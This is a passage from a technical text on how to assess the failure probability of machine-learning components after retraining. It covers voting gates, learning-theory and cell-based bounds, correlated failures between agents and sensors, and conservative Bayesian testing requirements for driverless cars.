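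The network gets 12 images of each sign. That number follows from the top taxiing speed (30 knots), the distance at which detection must begin (85 metres), the pilot's reaction time (3 seconds) and similar quantities. The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the system misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Engineers call this a voting gate, because its output occurs when at least a set number of its inputs occur. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

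P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the allowance. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The network can therefore miss one image in ten although the system may miss only one sign in 5,000.

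Most of that improvement depends on the images being independent, which they are not. Successive images show the same sign in the same light, and a frozen network responds to similar images in similar ways. If it missed either all 12 images of a sign or none, the system would miss 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the allowance. Much weaker dependence can also make the claim false. Suppose the network misses 9% of the images of ordinary signs, but 1 sign in 1,000 is too faded for it to detect in any image. The overall miss rate per image is 9.1%, which meets the requirement, but the system misses at least 1 sign in 1,000, which is five times the allowance.

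Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements. To verify those requirements, the assessor needs real sequences of images and should count missed signs as well as missed images. Pai also leaves false alarms to later work, so a rule that confirmed a sign after a single detection would look excellent in this calculation but might give the crew many false warnings.

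After an update, the allowance, the 12-image window, the voting rule and the limit on p still apply, provided that the camera and the aircraft's braking stay the same. The assessor has to measure the new network's miss rate and check how its misses cluster, because retraining could leave the average miss rate at 9% and still make the network consistently miss one kind of sign.

### A bound from learning theory

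Pai proves that the failure probability of a yes-or-no classifier equals what machine learning researchers call its generalization error, the expected share of mistakes on new inputs. Learning theory provides upper bounds on this error. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using such a bound in the hazard analysis, since it is more cautious than the measured error rate. A typical bound has the form

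true error ≤ error on the training data + f(H, D, δ)

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in H at once. H is the set of models that training could have produced, D is the training data, and f is a penalty that grows with the variety of models in H and usually shrinks with more data. The penalty is necessary because training selects a model that does well on D, so the training error is usually too optimistic.

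In Kaindl and Kramer's procedure, the developers train a model, measure its errors and calculate the bound. If the bound is too high, they add data, especially rare and difficult cases, and train again. Once the bound is low enough, the analyst combines it with the chance that the computer running the network fails, and carries the result up the fault tree to the hazard.

The bound covers every model in H, so developers who retrain on the same data from different random starting values only need to insert the new training error. But most updates bring new data, and then the developers have to recalculate everything. The theory also assumes that the training data and future inputs come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer warn that adding difficult cases may violate this assumption, for example if snow is far more common in the new training set than on the roads.

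The larger problem is the size of the penalty. In the simplest version of the bound, for a finite set of |H| models and n training examples,

f = √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A small network with one million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With a million training examples, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below 330%. More recent bounds are far tighter, but Kaindl and Kramer reported in 2020 that a leading one still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. Such bounds ranked models in roughly the right order, so they might help developers choose between candidates. They could not support a figure like 1 in 1,000.

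Testing on fresh data avoids the penalty because the model is already fixed when the assessor draws the test examples. Pai uses a standard result for this case: with

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

independent examples, the measured error is within ε of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, n is 26,393. To pin down the vehicle detector's miss rate to within 0.0005, the same formula requires about 15 million obstacles. The result applies only to the version that took the test, so after retraining the assessor has to measure the error again.

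### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, return to the weighted sum from the first section, but replace single demands with small groups of similar inputs, called cells:

P(failure) = Σ Op_i × λ_i

Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. Their introductory example is a set of points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps:

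1. Find the shortest distance between two points of different classes, and divide the square into cells slightly smaller than that. Every point in a cell should then have the same correct answer. Here this gave 250 × 250 cells.
2. Smooth the collected points into a continuous density, and read off Op_i for each cell.
3. Draw random points from each cell and count how many the model misclassifies, which gives λ_i.
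4. Multiply and add.

The estimated failure probability was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% if every cell had counted equally. The estimate was higher because the model made most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where many of the inputs fell.

The model's error on an ordinary test set was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model is robust to small changes in its inputs, but one of their assumptions could also contribute to it. In cells without labelled points, the method treats the model's majority answer as correct, so if the model gets such a cell entirely wrong, the method counts no errors there. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption fails where the model performs very badly, and suggest that people might label those regions. Retraining can create such regions. One way to find them is to look for cells without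 labelled points where the old and new versions disagree, since at least one must be wrong there.

The method also assumes that the collected data match the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. For photographs, the number of cells is astronomically large, so Dong and colleagues use a second neural network to compress each image to a handful of numbers, estimate the density of the compressed images, and test only a random sample of cells. Each sampled cell is one image and slight variations on it.

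Dong and colleagues tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Its detector must recognize six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. A hazard analysis traced how misclassifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to it, and this chain of events became one branch of a fault tree whose top event was the loss of a safe distance. The compression reduced each image from 196,608 numbers to 8. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images, lowered the detector's estimated failure probability. To set the limit on the top event, they suggested using the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but warned that there might be too little data on it. The study therefore demonstrates the method but does not produce a finished safety claim.

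Dong and colleagues also tested a physical ground vehicle that recognizes five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They took this as a warning that the technique can harm reliability if it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the ordinary test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the cell-based estimate of failure probability. The right measure for a claim depends on whether the variations in each cell resemble what the camera will capture in service. If real inputs look like the ordinary test images, adversarial training made the system worse.

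The cell method lets the assessor reuse the most work after an update. The cells and their weights describe the inputs, so they remain valid as long as the system is used in the same way. The assessor has to estimate every λ_i again, but this mostly takes computer time. At the 6.7 seconds per cell that Dong and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours. The assessor also has to discard any labels that came from the old model's majority vote.

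### When the detector improves and the vehicle gets worse

All three methods estimate the detector's failure probability in isolation. The fault tree then multiplies it by the backup sensor's failure probability, and an update can make the multiplication invalid even if both numbers are correct.

Suppose that 5% of obstacles appear in fog. The backup sensor misses 1 in 5 of these and never fails in clear weather, so its overall failure probability is 1 in 100, as before. The old detector missed 1 obstacle in 1,000 in any weather. Retraining halves its misses to 5 in 10,000, but half of the new version's misses are in fog. Per million obstacles, the results are:

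| | Old detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses in clear weather | 950 | 250 |
| Detector misses in fog | 50 | 250 |
| Detector and backup both miss | 10 | 50 |
| Brakes fail | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle fails to stop | 11 | 51 |

The backup now fails in 1 in 10 of the cases the detector misses, up from 1 in 100. The probability of the top event therefore rises from 1.1 to 5.1 in 100,000, although the detector has improved and the backup is unchanged. An analyst who updated only the detector's miss rate would calculate 5/10,000 × 1/100 + 1/1,000,000, or 0.6 in 100,000, and conclude that the vehicle had become almost twice as safe.

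The retrained detector must have missed at least 40 obstacles that the old one caught. If it had caught everything the old one did, the two sensors could have failed together on at most the original 10 obstacles, not 50. Forty obstacles are only 0.004% of the total, whereas even the most careful retraining in the image-classifier study by Yan and colleagues introduced new errors in 2.35% of cases. A very small number of new misses can outweigh a large improvement if they occur where the backup is weak.

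### Agents built on the same model

Dependence can be much stronger than in the fog example. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to a second, and a fixed program scored both. In a third of the missions, both agents used the same language model, Mistral Small 24B. In the rest, one agent used a different model, from the same company or another.

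| Models used | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different models, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different companies | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When the agents shared a model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which either did. Using two different models weakened this association significantly, but the agents still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Choosing models from different companies made no consistent further difference.

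When one agent hands its work to another, a bad result from the first can also spoil the second's input. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found that sharing a model had the same effect when the agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output.

Safety engineers would not accept components that fail 40% of the time, and stronger models might behave differently. The study includes two smaller tests in which the first agent rarely failed. The test with a Meta model as the first agent provides little evidence about dependence, because about two thirds of the responses were unusable and the first agent failed in only one of the remaining 635 missions. In the other test, the first agent used xAI's Grok 4.5 and failed in 33 of 1,901 missions (1.7%). The published rates imply that the second agent also failed in all 33, whereas independence predicts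 about 2. These agents worked in sequence, so some of the second agent's failures may have come from bad input.

The gate determines whether dependence between failures is harmful. If a mission needs both agents to succeed, dependence helps. The two same-model agents both succeeded in 59.7% of missions, but would have done so in only 38.1% if their failures had been independent. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, dependence removes most of the benefit of having it.

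An update can also create this kind of dependence. Suppose a company uses one model to draft answers and an older, weaker model to check them. If it replaces the checker with the model that writes the drafts, the new checker may make fewer mistakes overall but catch fewer of the mistakes in the drafts. Once both roles use the same hosted model, each later update affects two basic events at once.

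### Errors that pass from one module to the next

In a self-driving car, one module detects objects and another uses the detections to locate them. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in such a chain. A primary error comes from the module itself, such as when a detector misses a car in a clear image. A propagated error comes from bad input, such as when a detector misses a car because the camera supplied a noisy image. The two are hard to tell apart because a log doesn't record why a module went wrong, and because bad input doesn't always lead to a bad output.

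Researchers can get around this by causing errors themselves. For *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024), members of the same group injected errors into the camera-based detection, three-dimensional detection and localization modules of a simulated car. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* summarizes the resulting model, in which the error rate of module m at time t is

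λ_m(t) = own rate + Σ (rate triggered by recent errors in each other module)

This model fitted the data better than models that treated each module separately. The injected errors were artificial, so the study shows how errors spread but not how often they spread on real roads.

Because errors propagate, retraining the detector can change how often localization fails. Suppose that the detector is wrong 1% of the time, that 30% of its errors lead to a localization error, and that localization goes wrong by itself 0.1% of the time. The localization error rate is then about 0.1% + 1% × 30% = 0.4%. If retraining halves the detector's errors but makes them look more plausible, so that 80% of them pass through, the localization error rate rises to 0.1% + 0.5% × 80% = 0.5%, even though the localization software is the same. The analyst should therefore enter only the 0.1% as localization's own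 basic event, and remeasure the share of detector errors that pass through after each update of the detector.

### Bounds that do not assume independence

The most cautious response to dependence is to assume the worst case. The probability that two components both fail cannot exceed the smaller of their individual failure probabilities. For the retrained vehicle, this gives an upper bound of 50 in 100,000 for a joint sensor failure and 50.1 in 100,000 for the top event. The bound is safe but gives no credit for the backup. Similar bounds for longer chains can be equally unhelpful. If four components each work 75% of the time and a mission needs all four, the worst-case probability of success is zero.

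Bhardwaj and colleagues get better bounds by running all the components on the same missions and recording which ones succeed together. They then use an optimization program to find the worst case among all patterns of dependence that fit the measurements, within their statistical uncertainty. In a test with four agents built on the same model, all four succeeded in 53.3% of 717 missions. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, the method gave a lower bound of only 24.6% for this figure. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.2%. The method allows any dependence between the agents but assumes that the missions are independent.

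Fitting a standard statistical model of correlation usually gives a less pessimistic answer, but Bhardwaj and colleagues show that this answer can be too optimistic. They constructed two cases with three components each, in which the success rate of each component and each pair was the same in both cases. All three components succeeded together 39.2% of the time in the first case and 33.0% in the second. The standard model uses only single and pair rates, so it gives 39.2% for both. In simulations of the second case, a lower bound that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% of trials with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

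Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their guarantees to the model versions and mix of missions they measured. After an update, the team can keep the same calculation but has to run the components together again.

### Modelling the shared cause

If the analyst knows why two components fail together, the cause can go into the calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Any fault tree can be converted into one: an AND gate, for example, becomes a table that gives probability 1 if all the inputs occur and 0 otherwise. The analyst can then add a variable for the weather that influences both sensors:

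P(both miss) = Σ P(weather) × P(detector misses | weather) × P(backup misses | weather)

In fog, the retrained detector misses 250 of 50,000 obstacles, or 1 in 200. The fog term is 5% × 1/200 × 1/5 = 5 in 100,000, and the clear-weather term is zero because the backup never fails there. Their sum matches the table above. When the detector is updated, only its column needs new measurements, because the weather and the backup have not changed.

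*Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) applied this approach to two driving examples. In the analysis of collisions, perception failures contributed most, at about 46 failures per billion hours. In the analysis of failures to detect an object, the network could also be used to infer the likely causes of a failure. Given that detection had failed, the probability of adverse weather was 45.76% and the probability that something was blocking the view was 58.72%. These total more than 100% because both can be true at once. Retraining the detector to work better in rain would change both figures.

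The network accounts only for shared causes that the analyst has included. If the detector and the backup both perform poorly on partly hidden obstacles, a network that contains only the weather will treat their failures on those obstacles as independent. An update can also create a new shared weakness, so the assessor should check whether the existing variables explain the joint failures that actually occur.

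### A safety channel that is never retrained

Developers can also limit the damage retraining can do by keeping one protective component simple and frozen. In the vehicle, this might be a radar unit with a fixed rule that applies the brakes whenever something solid is within stopping distance. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues recommend that every tool call and external message pass through an independent check that the agent cannot disable or alter.

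Evidence about a frozen channel can keep accumulating while the learned component changes. The frozen channel also limits how often both sensors miss the same obstacle. Because the backup sensor misses 1 obstacle in 100, both sensors miss at most 1 in 100, however badly a retraining of the detector goes. If the frozen channel alone met the target for missed obstacles, no update to the detector could invalidate that part of the claim, provided the mix of obstacles stayed the same.

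Freezing the backup also makes new detectors easier to test. The developers can store recordings of obstacles the backup missed and run each new detector on them, because a joint failure happens only when both miss the same obstacle. In the fog example, the old detector would miss 1 in 1,000 of the recordings and the new one 1 in 200. That difference is much easier to see than a change from 10 to 50 joint failures in a million ordinary obstacles. The recordings must reflect how often the backup misses each kind of obstacle, and the developers must not train the detector on them.

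A frozen channel's failure probability can still change, because an update to the learned component can change the mix of cases that reach the channel. Suppose a fixed filter is meant to stop the billing assistant from revealing account numbers, and it catches every number written in digits but none spelled out in words. If the old assistant spelled out 1 in 100 of the account numbers it included in its replies and the new one spells out 1 in 10, the filter's failure probability rises from 1% to 10%.

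Retraining can also change the failure probability of the vehicle's backup, even though the backup itself is frozen and scans every obstacle, whatever the detector reports. If the developers also retrain the route-planning software, and the new version drives in fog more often, a larger share of the obstacles will be in fog. If that share doubles from 5% to 10%, the backup's overall failure probability doubles as well, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. The assessor therefore has to check the mix of demands for the frozen backup too.

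## How much testing one version can get

However an analyst builds the fault tree, someone has to measure the retrained component again, and the size of that test depends on how low a failure probability the claim needs. The shortest test that can support a claim is one with no failures. For the shutdown program, 3,000 clean demands supported a bound of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives the number of demands, n, for any failure probability p:

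(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

By this rule, 120 conversations without a serious failure are enough to support the billing assistant's limit of 2.5%. Developers can run a test of that size after every update. For deaths on the road, the same rule requires far more testing.

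### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's study for the American research organisation RAND, applies the rule to driverless cars. The death rate for human driving in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that no known fleet had that many cars at the time.

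The 275 million miles are enough only if there are no deaths. A fleet exactly twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of having none. With one death, the required total rises to 435 million miles by the same kind of calculation. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 deaths. According to Kalra and Paddock, that would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers.

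### Older arguments about very low probabilities

Software engineers ran into this problem long before driverless cars. In the early 1990s, some aircraft systems were allowed only about a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour or per flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails on one 10-hour flight in a billion. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a single copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

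Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not make the required testing practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the aircraft target after its developers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. They also pointed out that estimating a failure probability takes even more testing when it changes over time than when it is constant.

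Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the point with a simple formula. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure has to watch the program run that long without failing first, unless there was already good reason to trust it.

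Littlewood and Strigini also worried that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, whereas most models of improving software assume that each repair works or that occasional setbacks average out. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. The same problem arises each time a network is retrained.

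The lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system, the confidence required and how much testing someone will pay for. For a system that is retrained, it also depends on how long each version lasts. People have often cited Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper as if it set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years.

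### The lifetime of a version

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now drives far more miles than a hundred test cars could. In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) put the total at more than 200 million miles. A month later, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) put it at 271 million, almost exactly the distance in the RAND study. But Waymo's software changed over the years it took to drive those miles. Even if none of the miles had involved a death, they would support the 275-million-mile claim only if a single version had driven all of them.

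The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), or 3.8 million a week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the whole fleet receives a new version every six weeks. Each version then drives about 23 million miles. If nobody dies, the 95% bound is

3 / 23,000,000 ≈ 1.3 in 10 million per mile

That is 13 deaths per 100 million miles, 12 times the human figure. To close the gap, the company would have to keep one version in service for about 16 months or run a fleet 12 times as large. Releasing versions more often widens the gap, so a company that fixes problems quickly has less evidence about the version it is currently running.

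Even the bound of 13 is available only on the version's last day. The version has no record when it enters service, which is when someone has to decide whether to release it.

More common events are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At that rate, a new version would have about five crashes in its first week, and the upper 95% bound on its crash rate would be 2.7 per million miles, well below the human figure. This makes crashes a good early warning of a bad update. But they indicate the rate of deaths only if the ratio of deaths to crashes stays the same, and an update could easily reduce scrapes in car parks while making the car worse at joining a motorway.

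Developers can try to get around the cap by simulating the same billions of miles for every new version before release. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 36 times the RAND requirement. Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, but they argue that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment and the procedure that judges the results can be trusted. A simulated run without deaths supports a claim about deaths only if the simulator produces deadly situations as often as real roads do and detects the deaths that result.

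### Starting from a partial belief

If a version can't drive far enough for testing alone to establish its failure rate, the assessor needs other evidence. Bayesian inference lets the assessor express that evidence as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the failure rate written down before the test. The test results then shift this distribution towards the failure rates that make those results most likely. In this calculation, "95% confidence" means that the assessor gives a 95% probability to the failure rate being below p, whereas in the 3/p rule it means that a version with a failure rate of p would rarely pass the test.

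A prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence detailed enough to justify all of those probabilities. The prior's exact shape hardly matters when the data include plenty of failures, but it can determine the result when there are none.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor states the failure rate ε that the developers were aiming for and a confidence θ that they achieved it. The assessor also gives a floor, a failure rate that no real car could beat. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

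For a test without failures, that worst prior has just two points. It puts the whole probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, because a better car would have been more likely to produce the clean run. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the best rate that still breaks the claim, because a clean run is weakest as evidence against a car that only just fails. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

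θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as p and a rate 100 times lower as ε. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and p − ε is 1.079 × 10^−8, so n is 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, n is 476 million, much more than the 3/p rule requires. The last column of the table gives the time a fleet would need at 3.8 million miles a week.

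| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 124 |
| 50% | 273 million | 71 |
| 90% | 69 million | 18 |
| 94% | 18 million | 5 |

An assessor who starts 95% confident in the claim needs no test miles, because that is already the target. The reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior, and six weeks of driving adds very little to it. An assessor who starts at 90% reaches only 92% after six weeks, or 23 million clean miles. To reach 95% in that time, the assessor has to start at almost 94%.

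The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor said only that the rate is probably at or below ε, not how far below. If someone claims a rate 200 times lower than the human one, the worst prior still puts its 90% on a rate only 100 times lower, which is too high for the claim to hold, and no number of miles without a failure can change that. Claims slightly weaker than the goal are possible but take a great deal of testing. A claim that is 10% weaker takes 69 billion miles, compared with 25 billion under the 3/p rule. An assessor who has evidence for a second, stricter goal can add it, and the method will then support stronger claims.

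### Where 90% confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from history: of the similar systems that engineers verified in the same way, what fraction turned out to be as good as intended? Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the simplest case. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds next time is

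(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence that the next system will also succeed. But the goal is about one death in 9 billion miles. It would take 27 billion miles of road testing without a death to show that one past system had met that goal, so no developer of driving software can have eight such successes on record. Even for a less demanding goal, the formula assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

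A frozen safety channel, like the fixed-rule radar unit, is a more promising source because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. If it catches nearly everything that could kill someone, confidence in the channel carries over to the car. Such a channel might also justify treating the death rate as roughly constant while the learned parts change, which would remove the cap on evidence. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, since updates can still change the mix of cases that reach the channel.

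Expert judgement can fill some of the gap. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends structured interviews with experts, a method that has been used in nuclear risk assessment, and repeating the calculation for every value that remains defensible. If the experts could defend any value from 85% to 93%, the requirement for the car would range from 112 million miles down to 33 million.

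All of these beliefs are about a particular version. Unless the assessor can carry over evidence from the previous version, each update requires a new justification of θ as well as new miles.

### When a failure occurs

One death during the test would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million under the ordinary calculation. Under the conservative Bayesian formula, it would raise the requirement for the assessor with 90% prior confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, which would take nearly eight years to drive at the current rate.

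The reason is that a failure changes which prior is worst. A death is hardest to explain if the car almost never kills anyone, so the worst prior now puts its 90% at the floor instead of the goal, and Zhao and colleagues set that floor at one death in 10^15 miles. The death then counts heavily against the claim that the car met its goal. The requirement therefore depends strongly on the floor, and would be about 920 million miles instead of 1.6 billion if the floor were one in 10^12. Zhao and colleagues would estimate the floor from records of accidents that no driving software could prevent, such as burst tyres at speed, but no feasible road test could confirm a figure that small.

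After a company fixes a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to forget the failure and start the count again. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite this 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Assuming no change is sensible for a small patch to ordinary software, but it may be too generous for a retrained network, because the new version can fail on demands that the old one handled.

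### Predicting the next demands

The 2025 paper also extends the method to the chance that the system gets through its next m demands without failing, which an operator may care about more than a bound on the failure probability. The worst prior for one of these quantities is generally not the worst for the other, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the same prior for both produces results that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad therefore work out the worst prior for the new quantity. They let the assessor divide the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and state a probability for each.

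Salako and Muhammad's main example starts with an assessor who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, a common way to represent ignorance. This assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad then keep only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the failure probability is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The table shows how many demands the assessor needs in total.

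| Failures so far | All values equally likely | Worst prior that fits the three facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Most of the apparent evidence comes from the exact shape of the even spread, even though that spread looks modest. If a system meets 5,000 demands between updates, a version with no failures would pass with the full prior. With only the three facts, it would need to handle more than nine times as many demands without failure before the next update.

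With only two ranges, a single failure brings the worst-case probability of success to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that the assessor's stated beliefs were too weak to rule out a terrible system and that the remedy is to find evidence for a more detailed belief. That is a fair answer, but a team that retrains every few weeks may not have time to find that evidence.

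### Failures that come in runs

All these calculations treat demands as independent, but failures often cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022) list several causes in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Conditions may lead the system into a region of inputs where it keeps failing, one failure may corrupt its internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily more difficult, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

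A model with one extra number shows how much this matters. Let x be the overall failure probability and λ the probability that a failure follows another failure. The probability of n clean demands in a row is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, the demands are independent and the probability of completing n demands without a failure reduces to (1 − x)^n. A system that fails on 1% of demands then has a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so a test with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate that high. If λ is 90%, the system's failures come in runs of ten on average, and its chance of completing the same test without a failure is 73%. The assessor would need about 3,000 of these demands to get the evidence that 300 independent ones would provide.

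A clean run also contains no failures from which to estimate λ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, therefore let the assessor state a degree of doubt about independence and look for the worst case. They found that ignoring even a small doubt can make the result extremely optimistic. In the work on correlated tests, they also found that further success can eventually reduce confidence. If λ is close to 1, a bad system alternates between long periods of constant failure and long periods without any, so it can produce a very long clean run. As the run grows, this explanation becomes more probable relative to the alternative that the system has a low but ordinary failure rate. In some cases, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none, which makes sense if the failures are isolated,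 because isolated failures are evidence against long runs.

A vehicle's software version may be replaced before it has been tested in all the conditions that matter. A driving system released in May and replaced in June may complete 23 million miles without meeting ice. If ice is where it fails, those miles are closer to one favorable trial than to 23 million independent ones, because they were all driven without ice.

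### Failure records with missing detail

The assessor also relies on the log, which may record that something failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study examines a monitor in a driverless car that decides whether to override the driving software. The monitor can fail in two ways, by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. Whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it matters enormously after even one.

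Suppose the assessor sets a nonzero minimum for a monitor's total failure probability, but no separate minimum for each type of error. A very good monitor might then make only one type of error, such as missed interventions. Under the worst prior, a false alarm in the log rules out that very good monitor, and the assessor's confidence drops permanently to zero. If the log records a failure without its type, the analysis can't account for this possibility, and its result is that more clean operation can restore confidence. With a separate minimum for each type, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example, after about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, restoring confidence takes about 10 trillion more clean decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the analysis ignores the type.

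Those quantities are far beyond any real test, but the direction of the error also matters for smaller ones. An assessor can use the most cautious method available and still be too optimistic because the log is incomplete. As a safeguard, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. For two unlabelled failures, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two missed interventions, or one of each.

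Better logging avoids the problem, although some labels are hard to obtain. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from the data recorded before it braked. The log should also include the software version for every decision, because the results hold only between significant updates.

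## Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Suppose a driverless fleet has driven 69 million miles without a death. In the previous section's single-version calculation, an assessor who started out 90% confident that the software met its goal needed all of those miles to become 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Then the developers retrain the software. The assessor can start again from zero, pool the old and new miles as if a single version had driven them all, or give the old miles partial credit.

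Starting again with each new version is often sensible. The billing assistant needs only 120 clean conversations to support its limit of 2.5%, so there is little point in arguing about what the old version's conversations prove. For deaths on the road, starting again means another 69 million miles, or 18 weeks of driving by the whole fleet, and the assessor has to justify the 90% afresh for the new version. IEC 61508 nevertheless requires this, since it accepts evidence from previous use only if the system is identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can make a system far less reliable, but it seldom does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

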